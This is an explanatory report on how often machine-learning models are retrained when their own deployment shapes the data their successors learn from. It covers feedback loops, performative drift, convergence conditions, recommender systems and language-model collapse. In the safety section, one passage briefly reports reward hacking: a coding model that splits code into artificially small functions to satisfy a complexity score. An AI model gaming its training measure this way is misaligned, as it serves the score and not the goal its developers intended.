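# Retraining cadence as a safety variable for systems that learn from their own deployment

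## What is retraining cadence, and which systems learn from their own deployment?

Retraining cadence is how often the operator of a machine-learning model replaces the version in use with a newly trained one. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure fits to data. The *retraining interval* is the time between successive deployments of retrained models. It ranges from about a minute in some recommender systems to several months for many large language models.

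Any model whose subject changes will go stale without retraining. This report covers only models that have helped to produce the data that trains their successors. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) lists credit scores, online recommendations, digital ads, traffic estimates, chatbots and AI assistants among the systems whose predictions people react to. When an operator records those reactions and trains the next version on them, this creates a *feedback loop*, because the deployed model has influenced the behaviour its successor learns from. Many regularly retrained models have almost no such loop. For example, a speech recogniser that captions a talk does little to change how the next speaker talks.

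### One recommendation, followed through the loop

When a viewer opens a short-video app, the model predicts how long they would watch each of many candidate clips, including, say, a cooking clip. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a time limit of 20 milliseconds for 99 requests in 100. The app then shows the clips with the longest predicted watch times. The model's influence begins at this step, because the viewer cannot click on a clip that the app didn't show.

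The viewer taps the cooking clip and watches for a minute. That tap, or that minute, becomes the label, the recorded outcome that the next model is trained to predict. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube recommendation model trained to predict which videos users clicked, using logged clicks and a hand-designed score that gives some clicks more weight than others.

*Label delay* is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the outcome that shows whether it was right. For a tap, it is seconds. For a coding assistant, it can be longer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that their model receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect the wait to grow as the model takes on longer tasks. A shopper may buy an item days after first seeing it. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower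 defaults, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. If that bank deployed a new model every quarter and the typical default came in the third year, it would deploy about a dozen versions before the first one's mistakes showed.

The next step is logging, which is harder than it sounds because the model's inputs and the user's actions arrive separately and out of order. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, handles this in its recommender. One queue carries user actions and another carries the inputs to the prediction. A program pairs them by a key unique to each request. It keeps recent inputs in memory and older ones on disk, so it can match a purchase to a prediction made days earlier.

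Training on the paired records takes moments to days, depending on the method. A careful operator then evaluates the new model on test cases before anyone uses it. The *inspection window* is the time in which people or tools can check the new data and the new model before deployment. It can shrink to zero if the operator deploys new parameters immediately after training.

Deploying a retrained model also takes time. Large recommenders usually train on one group of machines and serve users from another, so the updated parameters have to be copied between them. Yu and colleagues calculate that copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a standard data-centre link takes more than 26 minutes, and copying all of it takes over four hours. Until the copy arrives, users still get recommendations from the old model.

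The *response time* is how long a population takes to adjust to a newly deployed model. Kehrenberg and colleagues put it at hours for drivers whose navigation app starts recommending different routes, and possibly years for loan applicants, who only gradually work out what the bank rewards. Response time differs from label delay because a label can arrive immediately but describe people who are still adjusting.

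### Three things the interval is not

Suppose the video app deploys a new model every Monday morning, so its retraining interval is seven days. The app trains each version on the last 30 days of viewing, in a run that starts on Sunday evening and takes ten hours.

The age of the data is separate from the retraining cadence. The oldest record in that training set is 30 days old when the run starts and about 37 days old when the model is retired. The app could train on a full year of records and still deploy a new model every Monday, or every hour.

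The interval also doesn't measure how often the parameters change. An *update* changes a model's parameters, and a *deployment* puts the changed model in front of users. The ten-hour run may contain many thousands of updates, but viewers encounter only the model produced by the last one. The feedback loop advances only when a model is deployed, because updates alone can't change what users do.

The length of the training run is easy to mistake for the interval as well. Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, in *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook*, described the company's systems as they stood around the end of 2017, when a run typically took hours or days. A later web summary under the same title, *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (2021), reproduces their table of workloads. Runs for News Feed and for Lumos, an image-understanding system, both took "many hours". Yet Facebook trained the News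 Feed model daily and Lumos only once in several months. Search models went the other way: training happened hourly although a run took a few hours, so successive runs must have overlapped. (The table counts training runs, and a run that fails its tests never reaches users.)

A single product can also have more than one interval. ByteDance's recommender sends out parameters for individual users and items about once a minute, and the shared parameters, which change more slowly, once a day. Facebook's face recogniser had a general model, which the company retrained after many months, and user-specific models, which it retrained far more often. A single interval for such a system doesn't show which part of the model is changing.

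### From scratch, incrementally, or without a break

Retraining from scratch discards the old parameters and fits new ones to the whole training set. It is the slowest method and usually the most expensive. It does not break the feedback loop, because the old records still reflect the influence of the models that were live when users produced them.

Incremental training starts from the last version's parameters and adjusts them to fit data that have arrived since. Because the same parameters hold both old and new skills, fitting the new data can overwrite what the model learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. If the new data contain no examples of an old skill, training on them won't correct the loss, so engineers often mix in older examples.

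Continuous online training shortens the time between updates further. The training machines process records as they arrive, adjust the model's parameters after each batch, and copy the parameters to the serving machines on a schedule. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, trains its live-stream advertising model this way, and *TAGR* (2026) reports that the system serves more than 400 million people a day. ByteDance combines batch and online training. It trains in large batches on historical data when its engineers change the model's design, then switches to online training once the model is live.

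The training method does not determine how often a new version is deployed. A model that trains continuously may be deployed once a day, and one trained from scratch may be deployed just as often if it is small.

### Drift from outside and drift from the model

Operators retrain models because the data drifts. *Outside drift* is change that would have happened whatever model was live. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this "intrinsic drift" and gives the example of public transport, where travel patterns differ between the working week and the weekend. *Performative drift* is change that the deployed model causes. If a bank starts to score applicants on their payment patterns, some applicants will change those patterns, and the correlations in the bank's old data will stop holding.

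Both kinds of drift appear in the log as a change in the numbers, and Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish them. They propose a method similar to a controlled experiment. For a trial period, the operator overrides the model and assigns predictions to groups of cases in a fixed pattern, then swaps the assignments and checks whether the data change accordingly. In simulated data, the method caught more performative drift when each trial lasted longer, because the feedback loop had more time to develop. It also raised false alarms in up to a fifth of the runs that contained no such drift. The researchers had to create the drift themselves because they knew of no real dataset in which anyone had detected it.

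Performative drift can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. It is self-fulfilling in the cooking clip example, where the model predicts a long watch time, the app promotes the clip, and people watch it partly because it is at the top of the screen. A navigation app causes self-defeating drift when it recommends a side road as the fastest way home from a concert and enough drivers take it to jam the road.

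Hardt puts both into one formula. The average outcome for a video X is

αf\*(X) + βh(X),

where h(X) is the deployed model's prediction, f\*(X) is something about the video that no prediction alters, such as its quality, and α is the weight of that part. The number β is the *feedback strength*, or how far the outcome moves when the deployed prediction moves by one unit. It is positive when predictions fulfil themselves and negative when they defeat themselves.

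As a made-up example, suppose the unchanging part of the cooking clip's watch time is 2 minutes and β is 0.5. If the model predicts 6 minutes, people watch for 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 minutes. The next version, fitted to that record, predicts 5, and people watch for 4.5. The version after that predicts 4.5, and they watch for 4.25. Once the prediction reaches 4, the outcome is also 4, and further retraining changes nothing. For the side road, suppose the saving is 12 minutes when nobody recommends it and β is −0.5. A prediction of 12 leads to a saving of 6, a prediction of 6 leads to 9, and a prediction of 9 leads to 7.5. The forecasts alternate above and below 8, getting closer each time.

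Fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one, deploying it and doing so again is *repeated retraining*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, who call it repeated risk minimization, write it as

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The new parameters θₜ₊₁ have the smallest average error ℓ on the data Z that people generate while the old parameters θₜ are deployed. A *performatively stable model* is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The prediction of 4 minutes is stable, although viewers would watch the clip for only 2 minutes without the model's influence. A stable model may not have the lowest error that a deployed model could reach, and repeated retraining leads to a stable model only under certain conditions.

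The formula does not include calendar time. Three rounds of retraining take three weeks if deployments are weekly and fifteen hours if they are every five hours, provided that people respond that quickly.

### How long the intervals are in practice

Language models used to be among the systems retrained least often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. Their own company, Cursor, makes a code editor and trains its models differently, using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they have earned a high score, or reward. The standard form of reinforcement learning needs *on-policy data*, meaning data generated by the same model version that is being trained. After each update the old data are no longer on-policy, so Cursor has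 to deploy the new version to get fresh data from real users.

Cursor also releases named versions of its coding model. Composer 2 came out in March 2026, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reported that Composer 2.5 came out on May 19.

| System | What reaches users | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance recommender | Parameters for individual users and items | About a minute | Liu and colleagues |
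| ByteDance recommender | Shared parameters | A day | Liu and colleagues |
| Cursor Tab, code completion | New version, including data collection for the next step | 1.5 to 2 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Cursor Composer, coding agent | New version under the same name | As little as 5 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Cursor Composer | Named release, 2 to 2.5 | About 2 months | Chowdhry |
| Most other language models | Named release | A few months | Jackson and colleagues |

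The two Composer rows show that a product's name doesn't reliably indicate how often its model is retrained. Nearly 300 five-hour cycles could fit in two months, but a customer who followed only the announcements would count one change.

### Why the interval is a safety variable

The interval between deployments limits how often a model can influence its successor. Quarterly deployment allows this four times a year, and a five-hour cycle allows it about 1,750 times. If the feedback loop is amplifying something harmful, such as a taste for ever more extreme videos, the harm can grow much more in a month at the faster pace. The same is true of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not want. One example from Jackson and colleagues' account of Composer is a model that splits code into artificially small functions to satisfy a measure of complexity.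 More frequent deployment reinforces such a habit more often, though it also brings in users' complaints sooner.

An operator that builds one version at a time must collect data, train the model and check it within the interval between releases. For Composer, all of this takes about five hours, including automated tests. A company that deploys quarterly can give outside testers a week or more with the finished model.

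The short interval does better on the third count. A fault stays live until a corrected version replaces it, and if the correction is ready at a random moment between scheduled deployments, it waits half an interval on average. That is two and a half hours on Composer's schedule and more than six weeks on a quarterly one. An operator that has kept an earlier version of the model can cut the wait with a *rollback*, which replaces the deployed model with that version. ByteDance saves a copy of its training parameters every day, mainly to recover from machine failures. A rollback restores the old parameters but doesn't change the log, so the next training run will use records of what users did under the faulty version unless someone removes them.

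## What is gained by retraining more often?

Operators who retrain often do so mainly to keep predictions accurate. A recommender trained on last week's clicks has no data on a video uploaded this morning, and it may keep promoting a football match that has finished. Retraining more often can also fix faults sooner and, for language models, supply fresh on-policy data. But the figures that companies publish in favour of frequent retraining mostly measure predictive accuracy, or the clicks and viewing time that better predictions bring.

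### How ByteDance got the interval down to a minute

Liu and colleagues made this case in 2022 for Monolith, ByteDance's recommender. Its models take up several terabytes and must keep serving users while their parameters change. Batch training waits until enough records have accumulated in storage for a run, while online training reads each record straight from a queue.

ByteDance can send new parameters to the live model every minute or so because most parameters belong to individual users and items. Each user or item has its own row of numbers, called an embedding, and only a small share of the rows change in a given minute. The training machines track which rows change and send only those. In Liu and colleagues' example, 100,000 rows of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes a minute.

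The shared parameters, which combine the rows into a prediction, are still deployed only once a day, when traffic is lowest. Users therefore get predictions from embeddings that are minutes old and a network that may be a day old, but the engineers noticed no loss from the mismatch.

### Thirty minutes against five hours

To measure the benefit of shorter intervals, Liu and colleagues replayed a public seven-day log of adverts and clicks from Criteo, an advertising company. They trained a model on the first five days and cut the last two into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive slices, equivalent to updating about every five hours, every hour or every half hour. At each slice, they copied the latest parameters to a simulated live model and scored the live model's predictions on that slice before training the original model on it. They also trained a comparison model in one batch and did not update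 it after day five.

The score was AUC (area under the curve), the percentage of pairs of adverts, one clicked and one ignored, in which the model rates the clicked advert higher. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Interval | Deployments in two days | AUC with retraining | AUC of the batch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 10 | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 79.78 | 79.44 |
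| 30 minutes | 100 | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Retraining every five hours gained 0.24 points over not retraining at all. Shortening the interval to one hour gained another 0.12, and shortening it to half an hour gained 0.02 more but took 50 extra deployments in two days. Liu and colleagues concluded that the interval should be as short as possible, but in their results hourly retraining achieved more than nine-tenths of the gain from half-hourly retraining.

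A gain of two hundredths of a point can still be worth money. Yu and colleagues cite studies at ByteDance and Tencent in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% accompanied revenue gains of 0.4% to 2.4%. The gain from the last step on the Criteo data is just below that AUC range, so a very large advertising business might pay for it.

Liu and colleagues also ran a week-long test on live traffic with one of ByteDance's advertising models. Online training beat batch training by 14% to 18% in AUC every day, at least thirty times the gap in the Criteo replay. Liu and colleagues don't say how often the batch model was retrained. If it was weeks old, the test compared a fresh model with a very stale one and can't show how much any particular retraining interval would improve AUC.

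Estimates differ widely even on the same data. Yu and colleagues, who also used the Criteo log, found that an hour without updates lowered AUC by 2.24% compared with updates every ten minutes. In Liu and colleagues' replay, two days without updates lowered it by less than 0.5%. The difference may arise because Yu and colleagues began from a checkpoint taken on the first day, while Liu and colleagues had trained on five days of data. A model with little training improves with almost any extra data, new or old. Tests like these don't separate the benefit of newer data from the benefit of more data, so they overstate the benefit of frequent retraining.

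### New parameters or new inputs

Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of freshness in *X-split Argus*. Their model ranks adverts in a real-time auction. They trained it on a year of logs, so one more day adds little to the amount of data. They then froze its parameters and tested it on days that began zero to four days after the last training record, while still giving it each user's latest clicks as input.

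The model's prediction error had been about 0.8% lower than the older production model's. With its parameters frozen, the model lost about 0.05 percentage points of this lead each day. At that rate the lead would disappear after roughly sixteen days, although the test covered only the first few.

A frozen recommender's performance declines slowly partly because its inputs include the user's recent clicks. If a user started looking at tents an hour ago, the model can respond to those clicks. It needs retraining only when the relation between past and future clicks changes, or when something appears that was not in its training data. A recommender that stores most of its information about a user in parameters specific to that user has to retrain to respond to the same clicks.

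Ploshkin and colleagues still decided that 0.05 points a day was worth having. They now retrain the live model daily on the latest three days of outcomes. Preparing the data, training and deployment take time, so the newest training record is one to two days old when the model makes predictions. Their test showed a larger gain at a gap of zero, so they expect further gains from updating even faster.

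New items are a harder case because nobody has clicked on them yet. In *Memory Layer*, Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) cut the delay before an item's embedding reaches the live model on Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video service, from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. The system then found more than twice as many of the relevant items among the freshest content, and engagement with new items rose by 5% to 6%. The redesign also gave a score to the 4% of items that previously had none, so we can't attribute all of the gains to the shorter delay.

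Yandex Music, a streaming service, deploys new parameters every ten minutes. Its *Sona Technical Report* (2026) reports a 4.5% rise in active users from the new recommender, but that recommender also replaced more than 15 separate components, and the test doesn't measure the effect of the deployment interval. After someone plays a song, it typically takes 45 minutes for a model that has learned from it to go live, including a 15-minute window for collecting the listening session. Deploying every five minutes instead of every ten would shorten the average wait by two and a half minutes.

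A retraining interval can be too short for the system to finish one run before the next is due. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated a schedule that called for retraining every 500 steps when training and deployment took 520. The system couldn't start a new run until the previous one had finished, so it skipped every second run and completed only about ten of the 20 planned.

### When a month is soon enough

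Shop sales change more slowly than video feeds. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting methods on two retail datasets. M5 holds daily sales of about 28,000 product lines at Walmart stores, and VN1 holds weekly sales of about 15,000 products from online sellers. He retrained each model at ten intervals, from one week to a year, and measured its forecast error over a full year.

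On M5, the retraining interval made no statistically significant difference to forecasts of a single sales figure. On VN1, retraining less often than every week slightly improved them. Even with no retraining, most methods lost less than 5% in accuracy. When Zanotti picked the best interval for each product separately, it was about three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten on VN1. The best intervals were shorter for forecasts of a range of possible sales, which shops use to decide how much spare stock to hold: about two weeks on M5 and four on VN1.

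Zanotti attributes this to stable demand, and warns that the result may not hold where the data drift strongly. Dasari's simulations cover that case. He changed the relation between inputs and outcomes partway through a synthetic data stream, a log of network intrusions and a set of loan records. He then compared a model that was never retrained, a model retrained a few times on a fixed schedule, and a model that adjusted its live parameters after every record, which amounts to the shortest possible retraining interval.

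| Data | Never retrained | Fixed schedule | After every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network intrusions | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loans | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Continuous adjustment raised the share of correct predictions after the change by nearly 12 percentage points over the fixed schedule on the first two streams, and by about one point on the loans. Also retraining the model from scratch brought no practical benefit, and it did slight harm on the loans because each new model discarded what the old one had learned from earlier records. Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that every outcome is known immediately. Loan outcomes take much longer, so even the one-point gain is a generous estimate.

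### What it costs

Computing costs rise quickly as retraining becomes more frequent. In Zanotti's tests, moving from weekly to monthly retraining often cut computing time by about 75%, but by less than 30% for some deep-learning models. For a retailer of Walmart's size working with daily data, he estimates an average cost of about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with no retraining.

Retraining can use very little energy. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used to retrain models that predict failures in data centres. It estimated that retraining the most energy-intensive model daily for a year would use about 11 million joules, or three kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour or two. Percentage savings matter more for larger models. Training only on recent data saved up to 25%. Retraining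 only when a detector signalled drift saved about 7%, 10% and 40% on the three datasets, using the best detector for each. But two detectors signalled drift so often on one dataset that retraining used more energy than the daily schedule, and another missed real drift, leaving the model out of date.

The network limits how often the largest recommenders can be updated. Yu and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the embeddings in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. In a 50-terabyte model, that means copying terabytes of data. On one test set, sending the changes every five minutes would have taken more than 60 minutes of transmission per hour. Yu and colleagues instead trained small corrections on idle processors in the serving machines, which took three to five minutes of computing per hour.

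Better engineering can therefore reduce the resources needed to retrain often. Na and colleagues cut the cost of training and publishing by 30% and made their system faster by removing a separate job that recalculated embeddings in bulk. *TubiFM* (2026) describes a video-streaming recommender that the company retrains daily from the previous version's parameters, which shortens each run. Ploshkin and colleagues report that their daily retraining uses little computing compared with continuously serving adverts.

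Staff time is harder to reduce through engineering. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) lists engineering effort and operational risk alongside computing as drawbacks of retraining too often. Regulated businesses have another reason to retrain less often. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) considers only periodic retraining, partly because insurers may find it difficult to keep changing a live model.

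### What the next batch of data can't show

Most of these studies score a model on the data that arrive next. In the replays, the model under test had no part in producing those data. Criteo's users were reacting to adverts that Criteo's own system had chosen years before, so Liu and colleagues' model could not change what they clicked. The retail forecasts had no effect on sales either. In a working shop, a forecast that is too low leaves the shelf empty, so nothing sells and the next model learns that demand is low. A replay therefore measures the benefit of keeping up with outside drift, but not any effect the faster schedule would have had on people's behaviour.

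Live tests do include the feedback loop, but that makes a rise in accuracy ambiguous. In the cooking clip example, the first model predicts 6 minutes and people watch for 5, an error of one minute. The error stays at one minute if the operator never retrains, and halves with each retraining. It shrinks because the model is adjusting to its own influence on viewers, whose tastes haven't changed. On a chart, though, this would look like a model keeping up with changing tastes, and would favour the shortest retraining interval on offer. The error disappears when the model predicts 4 minutes, twice what viewers would have chosen for themselves.

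The live tests were also short. ByteDance, Yandex Music, Tubi, and Ploshkin and colleagues each ran theirs for about a week. Ploshkin and colleagues checked again after a month and found that the gains had lasted, but they were comparing two model designs, not two retraining intervals. A week is long enough to count extra clicks but too short to show whether the recommendations are narrowing what people watch, which could take many rounds of retraining to appear.

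## When does repeated retraining settle, and when does it run away?

Repeated retraining can settle on one model, swing back and forth between models, or push predictions to become more extreme with each round. The outcome depends on how strongly people react to the deployed model and how strongly the training procedure reacts to the data they produce. In the basic theory, which measures time in rounds rather than days, the retraining interval affects only how soon the outcome appears.

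### From deployed model to data

Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from the same source whichever model is deployed. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that fixed source with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that people would produce if the operator deployed a model with parameters θ. For example, if a bank's model penalises applicants for having many open credit lines, some people will close a few before they apply, which they would have no reason to do if the model ignored credit lines.

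People respond to a given model in the same way whether it is the first that the operator has deployed or the fiftieth, and they finish responding before the next round begins. The operator usually doesn't know the map from θ to D(θ), and can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ.

When repeated retraining settles, it settles on a performatively stable model. This may not be the *performatively optimal model*, which is the one with the lowest error after people have responded to it. An operator can test for stability by training a new model on the data at hand and checking whether it beats the live one on the same data. Testing for optimality is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the operator would have to compare the live model with every other model, each on the data it would produce.

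### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model, from any starting point, if

sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness.

*Sensitivity* is the most the data can shift when the deployed parameters change by one unit. In the credit example, a sensitivity of 0.1 means that if the bank raises a feature's weight by one unit, applicants shift that feature by at most 0.1 units.

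The training error forms a bowl when plotted against the parameters. *Strong convexity* measures how steeply the bowl curves upward on all sides of its lowest point. A slight tilt moves the lowest point a long way if the bowl is nearly flat, but hardly at all if it is steep.

*Smoothness* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. Despite the name, a higher number means a less smooth loss.

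The condition comes from comparing two models, whose parameters differ by one unit, before and after one round of retraining. Deploying one instead of the other shifts the data by at most the sensitivity. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most sensitivity × smoothness, which moves the minimum, and so the next model, by at most sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity. If that number is one half, the distance between any two models at least halves each round. Retraining then converges to the same model from any starting point, and a starting error of 100 falls below 0.1 in ten rounds. If the number is above one, the two retrained models may be further apart than the original two.

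For squared error, strong convexity and smoothness are equal, so the limit on sensitivity is 1. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always 1 + sensitivity × prediction. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining produces these sequences:

| Sensitivity | Predictions, round by round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Grows by one each round |
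| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 | Roughly doubles each round |

At a sensitivity of 2, the stable prediction is −1, since 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. But retraining from any other starting point moves the prediction further from −1, so an operator would never find it by retraining.

The shape of the loss matters as much as people's behaviour. If the loss has no curvature, even a very weak response from people can keep retraining from settling. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is a straight line, so the best parameter always lies at one end of the permitted range. A tiny change in the data can send it to the other end, and the model alternates between the two for ever.

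A system that fails the condition may still settle, but it is not guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on about 18,000 people, who adjust three of their ten features to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled in a few rounds when people responded weakly, and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A gentler procedure, which moves the parameters by a single small step in each round, also settled under weak responses, although none of those runs met the condition under which the researchers had proved it would settle.

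The condition also loosens if the model affects only part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies a mixture of data that respond to the model and data that don't. The permitted sensitivity doubles if the model never affects half of the data, and rises tenfold if it never affects 90%. The unaffected part may drift for outside reasons, though, and then the stable model drifts with it. Retraining follows slow drift well, but when the outside changes are fast and unpredictable, each new model fits conditions that have already passed.

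### Cutoffs and endless swings

Many institutions act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction near the cutoff can cause a large change in the outcome. Such a system has no finite sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

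Suppose, as an extreme case, that a school tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating is one half or less, and that all the tutored students graduate and no others do. The first model predicts 0 for everyone, so the school tutors everyone and they all graduate. The retrained model predicts 1, so the school tutors nobody and nobody graduates. The next model predicts 0 again. No single prediction is stable here, and a shorter retraining interval only makes the school switch more often between tutoring everyone and tutoring nobody.

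Even where a stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the search is "PPAD-hard" even slightly past the convergence threshold. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by changing the retraining procedure in two ways. The operator trains each new model on all the data so far, not only the latest round, and then deploys a model drawn at random from all those trained so far. In the school example, the successive predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half. Farina and Perdomo proved that for strongly convex losses this random mixture becomes stable however people respond, and that its shortfall from stability shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

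Their guarantee covers only average error. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on all the data the mixture produced. Whether a particular student gets a tutor may still depend on which model the school happens to draw. The draw can also bring back the earliest models, which were the worst. A model trained on ten years of records will also be slow to adjust to outside drift in the eleventh.

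### A stable signal under strong influence

The convergence condition requires the model's influence to stay small. In a recommender, that influence may be large, since a clip's place on the screen can matter more than the clip itself. Hardt showed that retraining can still recover something useful if part of the outcome, such as a video's quality, doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the *stable signal*.

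If we write a and b for α and β in the earlier formula for watch time, the average outcome is a × stable signal + b × current prediction, where b is the feedback strength. Under squared error, the best single prediction for a varying outcome is its average, so the next model predicts that average.

Operators often add *regularization*, a penalty on large predictions. Training then minimises (prediction − outcome)² + d × prediction², where d sets the size of the penalty. The minimum lies at the average outcome divided by 1 + d. This gives

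next model = (a × stable signal + b × current model) ÷ (1 + d).

The model stops changing when it reaches a × stable signal ÷ (1 + d − b). Each round multiplies its distance from that point by b ÷ (1 + d), so the distance shrinks if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d, and grows if b is outside that range. If b is negative, the predictions also alternate from one side of that point to the other.

Take a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and d = 0, so that the model's prediction has nine times the weight of quality. Suppose a clip's quality is worth 4 minutes but the first model predicts 14. People watch for 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 14 = 13 minutes, so the next model predicts 13, and the one after that predicts 12.1. The stable prediction is 4, and the error shrinks by a tenth in each round, from 10 to 9 to 8.1. The error takes 22 rounds to fall tenfold, which is 22 months with monthly deployments and under five days with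 five-hourly ones, if people respond fully within each interval.

If b is 1.2 and the rest is unchanged, even a model that starts at the right value of 4 minutes predicts 5.2 in the next round, then 6.6, 8.4 and 10.4. Reaching 10.4 takes four months with monthly deployments and 20 hours with five-hourly ones. A shorter interval therefore makes an exaggeration shrink faster when b is below 1 and grow faster when b is above 1. Real viewing time would stop growing at some point, since a day has only 24 hours, but we can't find that point from the formula.

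A penalty above 0.2 stops the growth. With d = 0.5, the distance shrinks by a fifth in each round and the prediction settles at 1.33 minutes. This agrees with Perdomo and colleagues' condition, because the penalty makes the bowl steeper. But the penalty also deliberately makes the predictions wrong. When the prediction is 1.33 minutes, people watch for 2, so the operator gets stability but permanently underestimates watch time by a third.

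Hardt extends the result to yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, where the same recursion holds if the model's influence acts on the log-odds of a click. Hardt also extends it to cases where the signal or the feedback strength changes in a regular weekly pattern. The predictions then settle into a weekly pattern too, as long as the feedback strength always stays within the limits set by the penalty.

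### Rankings need only the order

A recommender has to rank better clips above worse ones, but it doesn't have to predict exactly how long people will watch each one. Hardt's second remedy for strong feedback relies on this. After each round, the operator rescales all the predictions by a common factor to keep their overall size the same, then deploys the rescaled version. The order of the predictions then approaches the order of the stable signal for any positive feedback strength.

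When b is 1.2 and the model isn't rescaled, the initial mistake grows as fast as everything else, so it permanently distorts the ranking. Rescaling keeps the model at a constant size while each round adds the same amount of quality, so old mistakes make up less and less of the total.

Convergence can be slow. Hardt measures the error as an angle between the model and the signal, and proves that the tangent of half that angle is multiplied by at most b ÷ (a + b) in each round. With a = 0.1 and b = 1.2, reducing the tangent tenfold takes up to 29 rounds. With b = 10, it takes up to 232, which is 48 days at five-hour intervals. At monthly intervals, it is more than 19 years, and the operator would have replaced the whole product by then.

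The result also assumes that the model influences every clip equally. Suppose clip A would get 2 minutes without the model's influence and has a feedback strength of 0.5, while clip B would get 1 minute and has a feedback strength of 0.8, perhaps because its thumbnail works well only at the top of the screen. By Hardt's formula for uneven influence, retraining without a penalty settles at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 minutes for A and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes for B. The worse clip ranks first, and both predictions come true. A penalty of more than 0.1 would restore the right order here, but the operator would have to know it was needed.

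A stable signal, meaning the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, need not be a good one. If people have a steady taste for outrage, a retrained model will learn it as reliably as it learns quality.

### Language models trained partly on model output

Language models learn from text, and they produce a growing amount of it. As Hardt recounts, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Nature*, and Alemohammad and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on generated output can degenerate, for instance by losing rare parts of the original data. This work, published in 2024, made the danger widely known as *model collapse*.

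Chance explains much of this. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text, and a model generates a thousand words for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear. A successor that never sees the word gives it no probability and never produces it, so the word is permanently lost if each later model learns only from the one before it.

Fresh human text does bring the model back. Hardt treats human text as the stable signal and generated text as the model's own influence. Suppose that each round's training data mix fresh human text with text written by the latest model. Each round then multiplies the model's distance from human text by the generated share of the data. If 90% of the data are generated, the distance shrinks by a tenth per round, as it did for the clip with a feedback strength of 0.9. The distance still shrinks to zero eventually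 if the fresh share falls from one half to one third to one quarter and so on. If the fresh share starts at one half and halves every round, about 29% of the original distance remains permanently.

In practice, developers rarely throw old data away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping the real data and adding generated data to it can prevent collapse. Hardt likewise found that a growing pool never makes the model worse, but also that keeping old data makes mistakes far slower to correct. The error falls by the same proportion in every round if developers discard old data, but only as a power of the number of rounds if they keep everything. The exponent is the fresh share of the data they add. The table compares the two rates for a starting pool the size of one round's additions.

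| Fresh share of each round's new data | Rounds to cut the error tenfold, discarding old data | Rounds to cut the error tenfold, keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 13 |
| 50% | 4 | About 130 |
| 10% | 22 | More than 10 billion |

At five hours a round, ten billion rounds would take over five million years. Keeping all the data is therefore a good choice if the first model was nearly right and needs little correction. But if early versions put a systematic fault into the pool, no realistic retraining interval would dilute it unless someone removed the records from those versions or added much more fresh text.

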